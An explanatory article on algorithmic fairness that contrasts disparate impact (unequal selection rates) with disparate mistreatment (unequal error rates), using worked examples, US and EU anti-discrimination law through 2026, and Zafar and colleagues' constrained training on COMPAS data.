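# Disparate impact, disparate mistreatment, and what absolute fairness gaps leave out

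## Binary classifiers, groups and the rates compared between them

An automated classifier can be unfair to a group of people by giving the group fewer favourable outcomes, which is called disparate impact, or by making more mistakes about its members, which is called disparate mistreatment. Both ideas belong to algorithmic fairness, the part of machine learning research that deals with unjustified differences in how models work for people of different gender, race or age. Researchers usually measure either kind of unfairness by calculating the same rate for two groups and subtracting one from the other. The meaning of the difference depends on which rate they use.

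### The classifier and its errors

A binary classifier is a model that puts each case into one of two classes. Examples include a spam filter and a bank's model that sorts loan applicants into those likely to repay and those unlikely to. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, describe the usual construction geometrically. Each person is a point whose coordinates are their recorded features, and training on past cases fixes a boundary through the space of points. The classifier predicts the positive class for people on one side of the boundary and the negative class for those on the other.

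Teaching material from the Alan Turing Institute defines the positive class as the one a model has to identify, which may be something bad, such as the presence of a disease in a medical test.

Suppose that an online shop wants to find its "high spenders" and sends premium offers to every user whom its classifier puts in that class. High spenders are the positive class, and in this case the positive prediction is also the favourable one, since the offers are worth having. The shop's users fall into two groups, which could be two age bands. Group A has 1,000 users, 600 of them true high spenders. Group B also has 1,000 users, 300 of them true high spenders. "True" refers to what people actually spend, whatever the classifier predicted, and the example assumes that the shop can read this off its sales records. (A real shop would find it harder, because some people spend more once they receive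 premium offers.)

The obvious way to judge the classifier is its accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. Accuracy can mislead badly when one class is rare. The Alan Turing Institute's example has 100 patients, of whom two have a disease; a model that declared all 100 healthy would be 98% accurate and would find nobody. A confusion matrix avoids this by counting each kind of right and wrong prediction separately. For group A the shop's matrix looks like this:

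| Group A | Predicted high spender | Predicted not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True high spender | 480 true positives | 120 false negatives | 600 |
| Not a high spender | 80 false positives | 320 true negatives | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The 120 false negatives are people who spend heavily and get no offers. The 80 false positives get the offers without being heavy spenders. Five rates follow from these counts:

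| Rate | Meaning in the shop | Calculation | Value for group A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | share of all users who get the offers | 560 / 1,000 | 0.56 |
| Base rate | share of all users who are true high spenders | 600 / 1,000 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of the other users who get the offers anyway | 80 / 400 | 0.20 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of true high spenders who miss out | 120 / 600 | 0.20 |
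| Precision | share of offer recipients who are true high spenders | 480 / 560 | 0.86 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is one minus the FNR, so here it is 0.80.

These rates are easy to mix up unless you check the denominator. The same 80 people produce an FPR of 0.20 when divided by everyone who is not a high spender, and a false discovery rate of 0.14 when divided by everyone who received an offer. The false discovery rate is one minus the precision. Zafar and colleagues group error rates by denominator. The FPR and FNR are fractions of a true class, while the false discovery rate and the false omission rate are fractions of a predicted class. The false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that are wrong, which for group A is 120 out of 440, or 0.27. Zafar and colleagues also include the overall misclassification rate, which for group A is 200 out of 1,000, or 0.20.

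Unlike all of these rates, the selection rate does not measure whether the predictions are correct. It would still be 0.56 if all 400 users who are not high spenders had received the offers and only 160 of the true high spenders had.

### Comparing groups

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender or age, by which an evaluator groups people to check a classifier's fairness. Many of these attributes come from anti-discrimination law, but an evaluator can choose any trait that matters in the setting. The attribute does not have to be one of the classifier's inputs. Even if the shop's model never used age, the shop could sort users into two age bands afterwards, make a confusion matrix for each, and compare the rates.

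This is a check of group fairness, which requires some chosen statistic to be equal across groups, whereas individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a Python package for measuring fairness, lists "group fairness" as another name for equal selection rates. In the wider and more common sense, equal selection rates and equal error rates are both forms of group fairness.

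Exact equality almost never occurs in practice, as Yeh and colleagues (2024) point out, even for models that are fair. An evaluator therefore needs a way to express how far apart two rates are, and there are three in use:

- The signed gap is one group's rate minus the other's, with the plus or minus sign kept.
- The absolute gap is the signed gap with its sign removed.
- The ratio measure is the smaller rate divided by the larger.

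For example, the shop's base rates are 0.60 for group A and 0.30 for group B. The signed gap is +0.30 if the shop subtracts B's rate from A's and −0.30 if it subtracts A's from B's. The absolute gap is 0.30 in either order, and the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.50.

With more than two groups, there is no single pair of rates to compare, so Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* uses the largest and smallest group rates. Its difference is the largest rate minus the smallest, which is never negative, and its ratio is the smallest divided by the largest.

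### From clicks to a predicted class

The shop's classifier is a small case of user profiling, also called user modelling: inferring a person's traits, interests or behaviour from data in order to tailor a service. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the practice to the late 1970s and describes an early system, Grundy, that assigned each reader to one or more stereotypes and suggested novels to match.

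Profiling systems long relied on what people entered in forms and surveys. Users were reluctant to supply personal information that way, according to *Recent Advances in Fairness Analysis of User Profiling Approaches in E-Commerce* (2023), and modern systems infer it from behaviour instead.

To predict a user's class from behaviour, the shop first logs who clicked on or bought what. It then arranges the log as a graph in which users and products are nodes and each click or purchase is a link. One public dataset from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, as prepared in *Fairness Analysis of Graph Neural Networks for Behavioral User Modeling* (Purificato, 2025), has 166,958 users, 64,553 products and 427,464 links. A model uses the graph to compute each user's profile, a list of numbers, and a last step converts the profile into a class.

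To train such a model, the shop also needs to know the correct class for some of its users. For data from another retailer, JD, Purificato calculated how much each person had spent from the number and prices of the items they had bought, and used the resulting spending level as the class to predict. The Alibaba data already had three grades of consumption, and Purificato merged the middle and high grades into one class for the binary version of the task, which is nearly the same as the shop's. Who counts as a "high spender" therefore depends partly on where someone chose to set the cutoff.

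The models in these experiments are graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN builds each user's profile by repeatedly combining the user's own data with the profiles of linked users or items, a process called message passing. People tend to be linked to others who share traits such as age or region, so message passing makes profiles within a group more alike. The predictions can then correlate with a trait even when the trait is not an input to the model.

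A small calculation makes the mechanism concrete. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, start from a GNN design called APPNP, in which an ordinary neural network first processes each user separately and a second stage then spreads the results along the links. Simplified to a single score per user, each round of spreading works like this:

new score = γ × user's original score + (1 − γ) × average score in the user's neighbourhood

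Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original score is kept. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a shop sends offers to anyone who scores 0.50 or above. Two users have identical browsing records and the same original score of 0.45. One has links mostly to people in group A, whose scores average 0.65, and ends the round at 0.55. The other has links mostly to people in group B, whose scores average 0.35, and ends at 0.40. Only the first user gets the offers, even though the model's data has no column for group membership.

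*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) examined two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network, with the user's region as the sensitive attribute, and a network of about 400 NBA players, with nationality (US or overseas) as the attribute. In one Pokec sample, 95% of links joined people from the same region, compared with about 54% expected from random linking given the sizes of the two groups. In the NBA network, 73% of links joined players from the same nationality group, compared with roughly 61% expected by chance, so the tendency to link within groups was much weaker.

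They then trained an ordinary neural network, which ignores the links, and a standard GNN to predict a person's field of work on that Pokec sample. The absolute gap in selection rates was 3.8 percentage points for the ordinary network and 9.9 for the GNN, and the gap in TPRs was 2.2 points and 9.1 points, respectively. The GNN was also more accurate (70.2% against 65.3%), which is the reason to use it.

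For the basketball players, the gap in TPRs nearly tripled, from 6.1 points to 17.8, but the gap in selection rates rose only from 6.0 points to 7.9, which is small compared with the variation between training runs. Dai and Wang also added a summary of each person's position in the graph to the ordinary network's inputs. In the basketball data, this produced a larger gap in selection rates, 10.9 points, than the GNN did. So message passing is probably not the only cause, and some of the group difference seems to come from the links themselves, however a model uses them.

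*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) says that a link's effect on the predictions depends on its position as well as on whether the two people share a trait, because a user with very many links takes part in many rounds of mixing and can spread a group's pattern widely.

### Where the dispute comes from

Disparate impact and disparate mistreatment took their present form in a 2017 paper by Zafar and colleagues. They wrote that anti-discrimination law typically distinguishes disparate treatment, in which the decision about a person changes with their sensitive attribute, from disparate impact, in which outcomes differ between groups. They proposed a third notion, disparate mistreatment, in which misclassification rates differ between groups, for cases where records show what the right decision would have been.

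Criticism of the absolute gap came six years later, from within research on user profiling. In the workshop paper *What are we missing in Algorithmic Fairness?*, Purificato and De Luca (2023) observed that most fairness assessments reduced both the predicted class and the sensitive attribute to two values, then reported the absolute difference between the two groups' scores. They objected to the absolute difference because it hides which group is at a disadvantage. The work they re-examined included one of Purificato's own studies, from 2022.

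Researchers have continued to use absolute values despite the objection to them. The e-commerce overview that Purificato and colleagues presented in November 2023 defined its fairness scores with absolute values, and in October 2026 Kariotakis and Konar measured unfairness in classification as the largest absolute difference in selection rates between any two groups.

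## Disparate impact: unequal shares of favourable outcomes

Machine learning researchers borrowed the concept of disparate impact from American employment law, where it describes a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but has unequal effects on different groups. They kept the comparison of effects and dropped most of the rest of the legal doctrine, including the employer's chance to justify the practice.

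### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), Black employees challenged a power company that required a high-school education or a pass in a standardised intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* reproduces the Court's holding that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". An employer could still use a test with unequal results if it was related to job performance, and the Court called business necessity the "touchstone".

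Griggs set no numerical threshold for disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted one, the four-fifths rule, in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. According to the EEOC (2024), federal agencies compare each race, sex or ethnic group with whichever group has the highest selection rate. If a group's own rate is below four-fifths of that figure, they will "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

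Suppose an employer's screening software passes 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35. The absolute gap is 0.15, and the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is below four-fifths. At least 80 women would have to pass for the ratio to reach 0.80.

The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant. If the software had passed 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in three. A smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. If the software had passed 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that big less than one time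 in a thousand. Agencies may also discount a gap if a special recruiting programme has made one group's applicants unusual, or find adverse impact despite a small gap if the employer has discouraged a group from applying.

The rule also covers only employment, and the guidelines expressly exclude age discrimination, so the online shop with its two age bands falls outside them for both reasons.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

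A ratio below four-fifths does not settle a lawsuit. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a case that gets as far as trial now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is otherwise critical of the doctrine:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
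2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

The first step requires more than a pair of selection rates. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court ruled that this contrast was not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. The parties may also disagree about whom to compare. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of firefighters hired to serve Brooklyn. The relevant population could be the borough or all of New York City, and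 some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

In the screening example, the ratio of 0.70 helps the women only with the first step. The employer could keep the software if it showed that the scores predict job performance and nobody could point to a workable alternative that passed more women.

European Union law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is unlawful if it would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The European Court of Justice had already developed this kind of test in sex discrimination cases such as Bilka-Kaufhaus (1986), in which a German department store excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme and most of its part-time workers were women. The directive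 has no four-fifths rule. Claimants can use statistics but do not always need them, since the directive covers disadvantages that a rule would cause as well as those it has already caused. EU directives on race and sex apply to goods and services as well as work, whereas the one covering age applies only to work.

### The definition in machine learning

Zafar and colleagues reduce disparate impact to a single equation. With ŷ for the predicted class and z for the sensitive attribute, a binary classifier has no disparate impact if

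P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1)

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the probability of a positive prediction to be the same in both groups. These probabilities are the groups' selection rates, so the gap of 0.15 and the ratio of 0.70 in the screening example both measure how far the software is from parity.

The ratio depends on which group's rate is the denominator. Watkins and colleagues criticise an influential definition, published by Feldman and colleagues in 2015, that always divides by the majority group's rate and counts a ratio of 0.8 or below as disparate impact. If the minority's rate is 0.50 and the majority's is 0.35, the ratio is 1.43, which does not count as disparate impact, although the imbalance is just as large as it would be if the two rates were swapped. The 1978 guidelines divide by the highest rate, whichever group has it. For two groups,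 this is the same as dividing the smaller rate by the larger.

It also matters which outcome is the favourable one. Zafar and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells police whom to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. It stops all three men in the example and two of the three women. The positive prediction is a stop, but the benefit is being left alone. The absolute gap is 0.33 for either outcome. The ratio is 0.67 for stops and zero for being left alone, because no man was. (Whether ratios are better than differences is a separate question, which depends on how high or low the rates are.)

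### Why compare selection rates at all?

Ignoring whether predictions are correct looks like a serious defect in a test of fairness. Zafar and colleagues regard it as an advantage in some settings. Their argument, with its steps separated, goes like this:

1. To calculate selection rates, an evaluator needs only the predictions and each person's group, not the true classes.
2. In areas such as recruiting and lending, the only labels available are often past human decisions, and some of those decisions were biased.
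3. Error rates measured against biased labels can hide the bias.
4. So where past decisions are unreliable, selection rates can reveal a disadvantage that error rates miss.

The third step is the least obvious, so here is an example. Suppose two groups each have 100 job applicants, and 50 in each group could do the job well. Past recruiters accepted all 50 from the first group but only 30 from the second. A developer trains a classifier that reproduces these decisions perfectly. Measured against the recruiters' decisions, its false positive and false negative rates are zero for both groups, so it is perfectly fair by that standard. But its selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, and the gap of 0.20 is a sign that something may be wrong.

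More data from the same process would not necessarily help. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of someone it did not hire.

However, the gap in the example reveals bias only because the two groups were assumed to be equally qualified. An evaluator with untrustworthy labels usually doesn't know whether the groups are equally qualified. Without some reason to think that an unbiased process would select both groups at similar rates, a gap of 0.20 is a reason to investigate, but bias may not account for all of it. Equal rates don't rule out bias either, since biased recruiters might have selected a better-qualified group at the same rate as the other.

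### Differences that have a justification

Zafar and colleagues themselves object to using statistical parity where reliable labels exist. If an evaluator can tell which decisions were right, some differences in outcomes have a good explanation, such as the candidates' qualifications, which a requirement of equal rates would ignore. In the online shop, a classifier that selected every high spender and nobody else would have selection rates of 0.60 for group A and 0.30 for group B. The ratio would be 0.50, well below four-fifths. Equalising the rates would mean denying offers to high spenders in group A, making offers to users in group B who are not high spenders, or both.

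Zafar and colleagues cite Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) for the claim that such a requirement risks "reverse-discrimination". The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion. White firefighters did better than the others, and the department discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII's ban on disparate treatment, because the department had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a suit.

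Ricci supports the objection only in part. The Court ruled that an employer may not throw out a test because of the racial pattern in its results without strong evidence of liability. It did not rule that comparing selection rates was wrong, or that disparate impact was an invalid basis for a claim. The case is also not a clean example of decisions whose correctness is known. An exam shows who answered the questions well, but not whether those people would make the best fire officers, and the intelligence test in Griggs raised a similar problem.

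Defenders of the notion can also reply that the law has always allowed for justified differences at the second step, so the comparison of rates does not have to account for them. A developer can likewise measure the gap first and then ask what explains it. This seems to me a sound defence of measuring selection rates, but it does not justify training every classifier until its rates are equal, because that practice remedies the gap without first asking what explains it.

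The labels also affect how much weight a justification deserves. If the shop's premium offers encourage people to spend more, some of the difference in spending may come from who received those offers in the past.

### The ratio and the legal doctrine

Watkins and colleagues make a different complaint, that researchers use "disparate impact" for three separate things: a body of law, a court's finding that someone has broken it, and a ratio with a threshold of 0.8. The ratio is a simplified version of the four-fifths rule, which was only a small part of the law. When researchers turned the rule into a formula, they dropped the exceptions for small samples and unusual applicant pools, the employer's defence, the search for alternatives, and the limit to employment.

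Software spread the simplified version of the four-fifths rule. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness tools in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas, an open-source auditing tool, also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to measures the rule does not cover, such as the false positive rate. Fairlearn was the exception. It used the plain name "selection rate ratio" and gave no threshold, but one data scientist who couldn't find a threshold there took the 80% figure from another toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360.

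The four-fifths rule can be useful without being the law. A company that screens thousands of applicants needs some way to decide which gaps to look into first, and federal agencies adopted the rule for roughly that purpose. Watkins and colleagues accept that regulators with limited resources use it outside court. But they also call the ratio "irrelevant" to a legal finding, which is too strong, because selection rates are part of the evidence at the first step, even though courts give more weight to significance tests. They are right on the narrower point that a classifier with a ratio of 0.84 may still break the law, one with 0.70 may be lawful, and a toolkit that labels the first "fair" has no legal basis for doing so.

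### US law in late 2026

The doctrine that these tools simplify is now in dispute. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) lists the main instructions. Agencies are to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review pending investigations and lawsuits, and stop relying on earlier presidential approvals of the doctrine. The Attorney General is to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

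An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the changes since then have mostly concerned enforcement and agency rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule that removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". The agency had taken more interest in such tools in May 2023, when it issued *Title VII and AI* on how existing rules might apply to them.

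The largest step so far came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who can be liable for effects alone have an incentive to adjust decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, the Constitution forbids the government to push them into doing so. The office therefore reads Title VII as covering only practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is reasonable or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective.

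Ricci shows that the incentive is real, although the Court there penalised the employer for giving in to it. Griggs is a harder problem for the opinion. The Supreme Court found the company liable after the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and it struck down a high-school education requirement, among others. The Office of Legal Counsel now lists high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related. It argues that Griggs involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point, but the Court did not rest its decision on those facts. The opinion's best support is Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar reading of part of the Voting Rights Act, limiting liability to cases with a strong inference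 of intentional discrimination.

CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* explains that the opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Private plaintiffs can still bring and win disparate-impact claims under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Crowell & Moring also expects employers to use the Justice Department's arguments in their defence. The opinion does not address age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under a separate statute since 2005.

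The EEOC has been bringing its own rules into line:

- In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their workforces.
- By 8 October it had voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as reported by Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.
- It also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the 1978 guidelines, and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

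The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule on the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December, so the four-fifths rule probably remains in the guidelines for now. Even if the EEOC withdrew it, that would not change the text of Title VII or how other agencies apply the guidelines.

States are another source of liability. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the NFHA (2026), a fair-housing campaign group that welcomed the move. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may also require employers to keep collecting data on race and sex.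 The executive order could limit what states do, because it directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

New York City goes further than most jurisdictions by requiring the statistic itself. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest rate of any category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The women in the screening example would have an impact ratio of 0.70. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the software without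 breaking this law. The auditor does not have to check for differences by age.

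## Disparate mistreatment: unequal rates of error

When records later show what the right decisions were, Zafar and colleagues compare the groups' misclassification rates instead of their selection rates, which don't measure whether decisions are right. They call any difference in misclassification rates disparate mistreatment.

### Which mistakes to compare

The definition has five versions, one for each misclassification rate. With y for the true class and ŷ for the predicted class, a mistake is any case where ŷ ≠ y, and each version requires the probability of a mistake to be the same in both groups:

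| Version | Whose predictions count | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall misclassification rate | everyone's | none |
| False positive rate (FPR) | people truly in the negative class | y = −1 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | people truly in the positive class | y = 1 |
| False discovery rate | people predicted positive | ŷ = 1 |
| False omission rate | people predicted negative | ŷ = −1 |

Which error rate to equalize depends on how much harm a mistake does and to whom. In bail decisions, a false positive is a person the court detains who would not have reoffended. Zafar and colleagues suggest that equal FPRs may be enough there, since releasing a guilty person may be more acceptable than jailing an innocent one. In lending, a false negative is a creditworthy applicant the bank rejects, so equal FNRs may matter more. If a positive prediction leads to expensive medical treatment, the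 false discovery rate may be the better choice, because it is the share of treated patients who did not need treatment. The false omission rate would matter to patients who go home after a negative prediction, since it is the share of them who are ill.

The overall error rate counts all mistakes equally, which can be a drawback. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) uses it to evaluate software that reviews requests for medical treatment. The software can wrongly approve a request or unnecessarily escalate one. The evaluation counts both as errors and subtracts one group's error rate from the other's. Two groups could have the same error rate even if one got all the wrong approvals and the other got all the unnecessary escalations.

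### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

Zafar and colleagues use their police-stop example to separate disparate mistreatment from the two older notions. The inputs are whether each pedestrian has a suspicious bulge in their clothing and whether they are near a crime scene. C1, C2 and C3 are three possible classifiers:

| Pedestrian | Bulge | Near crime scene | Has weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
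| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

The rates for men and women are:

| Classifier | Share stopped (men / women) | FPR (men / women) | FNR (men / women) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
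| C1 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.50 |
| C2 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.50 |
| C3 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

Disparate treatment occurs when a classifier's prediction changes with a person's sensitive attribute while their other features stay the same. A classifier avoids it if P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the prediction, z is the sensitive attribute, and x is the person's other features.

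C1 passes this test, because it makes the same decision about any man and woman with the same features. But it has disparate impact, since it stops more of the men, and disparate mistreatment, since it misses half of the armed women and none of the armed men. C2 stops two people of each sex, so it has no disparate impact. But it has disparate mistreatment, since all its decisions about men are right and two of its three decisions about women are wrong. It also has disparate treatment, because Man 1 and Woman 1 have identical features and it stops only the man.

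C3 has equal stop rates and equal error rates, and it passes all five versions of the mistreatment test. It still treats like cases differently, because it stops Woman 2 but not Man 2, although both have a bulge and neither is near a crime scene. Its error rates are also high, despite being equal. C3 is the least accurate of the three, wrong about four of the six people, compared with three for C1 and two for C2.

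For these six people, a classifier can avoid disparate treatment, impact and mistreatment all at once. A rule that stopped only people with both a bulge and a nearby crime scene would stop Man 1 and Woman 1. It would have an FPR of zero and an FNR of 0.50 for each sex, and would make only two mistakes.

### Training for equal error rates

Ordinary training chooses the boundary between the two classes that minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the training data. A direct way to prevent disparate mistreatment is to add the condition that the groups' error rates differ by only a small amount. This condition is awkward to work with because error rates jump instead of changing smoothly as the boundary moves. A slight move often changes nobody's predicted class, and then a further tiny move changes someone's.

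Zafar and colleagues therefore use a substitute that takes distance into account. Each person in the training data gets a number:

g = min(0, y × d)

Here d is the person's distance from the boundary, with a plus sign on the positive side and a minus sign on the negative side, and y is 1 or −1. For a correct prediction, y and d have the same sign, so g is zero. For a mistake, g is minus the distance, so a person far on the wrong side counts for more than one who is barely over the line. The next step is to calculate the covariance between g and the sensitive attribute z, which is 0 for one group and 1 for the other:

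covariance = average of (z − mean of z) × g

Training then minimises the loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, where c is a small number. To target the FPR, it calculates the covariance only over examples whose true label is negative, and to target the FNR, only over those whose true label is positive. Both limits are needed because, with only an upper limit, training could overcorrect and shift most of the mistakes to the other group.

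The substitute is imperfect because the covariance can be zero even when the groups' error rates differ. Suppose each group has two people. The classifier is wrong about one person in group 0, at a distance of 0.6, and about both people in group 1, at a distance of 0.3 each. The mean of z is 0.5, so group 0 contributes 0.3 to the sum and group 1 contributes −0.3. The covariance is zero, although the error rates are 50% and 100%. Zafar and colleagues also point out that their algorithm does not guarantee the best possible boundary.

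The method needs the sensitive attribute only during training, so the finished classifier can make decisions without using anyone's group, which rules out disparate treatment as well. Zafar and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which the FPR was 0.25 for one group and 0.06 for the other. The constraint reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.02, and accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.80. Some of the improvement was levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. False positives became rarer in the first group but more common in the second. When the classifier could also use the sensitive attribute in its decisions, accuracy stayed at 0.85 and the FPR gap disappeared, but a gap of 0.25 opened between the FNRs, which had been equal.

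*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) builds on this idea by adding a penalty to the loss for gaps between groups in true positive rate (TPR), instead of setting a fixed limit on those gaps. The method works with any classifier that can give individual people different weights.

### The COMPAS experiment

COMPAS is a commercial tool that many US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Zafar and colleagues trained their own classifier on ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The data covered 5,278 people, and 52% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

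Without constraints, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.668. Its false positive rate was 0.35 for black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 0.31 for black defendants and 0.61 for white defendants. So it was more likely to wrongly label black defendants who did not reoffend as future offenders, and to miss white defendants who did reoffend.

Other versions of the definition give a different picture of the same classifier. Combining these rates with the numbers of people in each group gives an overall error rate of about 33% for black defendants and 34% for white defendants, which is hardly a gap at all. The false discovery rate even points the other way, at roughly 0.32 for black defendants and 0.40 for white defendants. (Several impossibility results show that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ.)

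The table shows what the constraints achieved. Each gap is the rate for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants.

| Training | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 0.668 | +0.18 | −0.30 |
| Constraint on FPR | 0.660 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| Constraint on FNR | 0.662 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Constraints on both | 0.661 | +0.03 | −0.11 |

With both constraints, the classifier made about 18 more mistakes among the 2,639 people in the test half of the data. That is a small loss of accuracy for such a large reduction in the gaps. But a gap of 11 percentage points in the FNR remained, which Zafar and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. The mismatch between the covariance and the error rates may be another reason.

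A simpler method, which repeatedly retrains the classifier with heavier penalties for mistakes about the worse-off group, did slightly better on these data. It reached gaps of +0.01 and −0.09 with an accuracy of 0.660, but it did much worse on some of the artificial data. The experiment also did not test the main advantage of Zafar and colleagues' method, because race was one of the classifier's inputs. They report only the gaps after training, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from fewer false positives among black defendants and how much from more among white defendants.

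### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, independently arrived at nearly the same notion. Their criterion of equalized odds requires both the TPR and the FPR to be equal across groups. Since the FNR is one minus the TPR, this is the same as having no disparate mistreatment in either the FPR or the FNR. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal TPRs. In lending, it means people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but it doesn't constrain how the bank treats people who would default.

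The two teams differ more in method. Hardt and colleagues adjust the trained model's output without changing the model itself, using different thresholds for different groups and sometimes a random element. For example, suppose a classifier has an FPR of 0.20 for both groups but a TPR of 0.80 for the first and 0.60 for the second. One way to satisfy equalized odds is to cancel 27% of the first group's positive predictions at random and reverse 7% of its negative ones. This lowers the first group's TPR to 0.60 and keeps its FPR at 0.20, without improving predictions for the second group.

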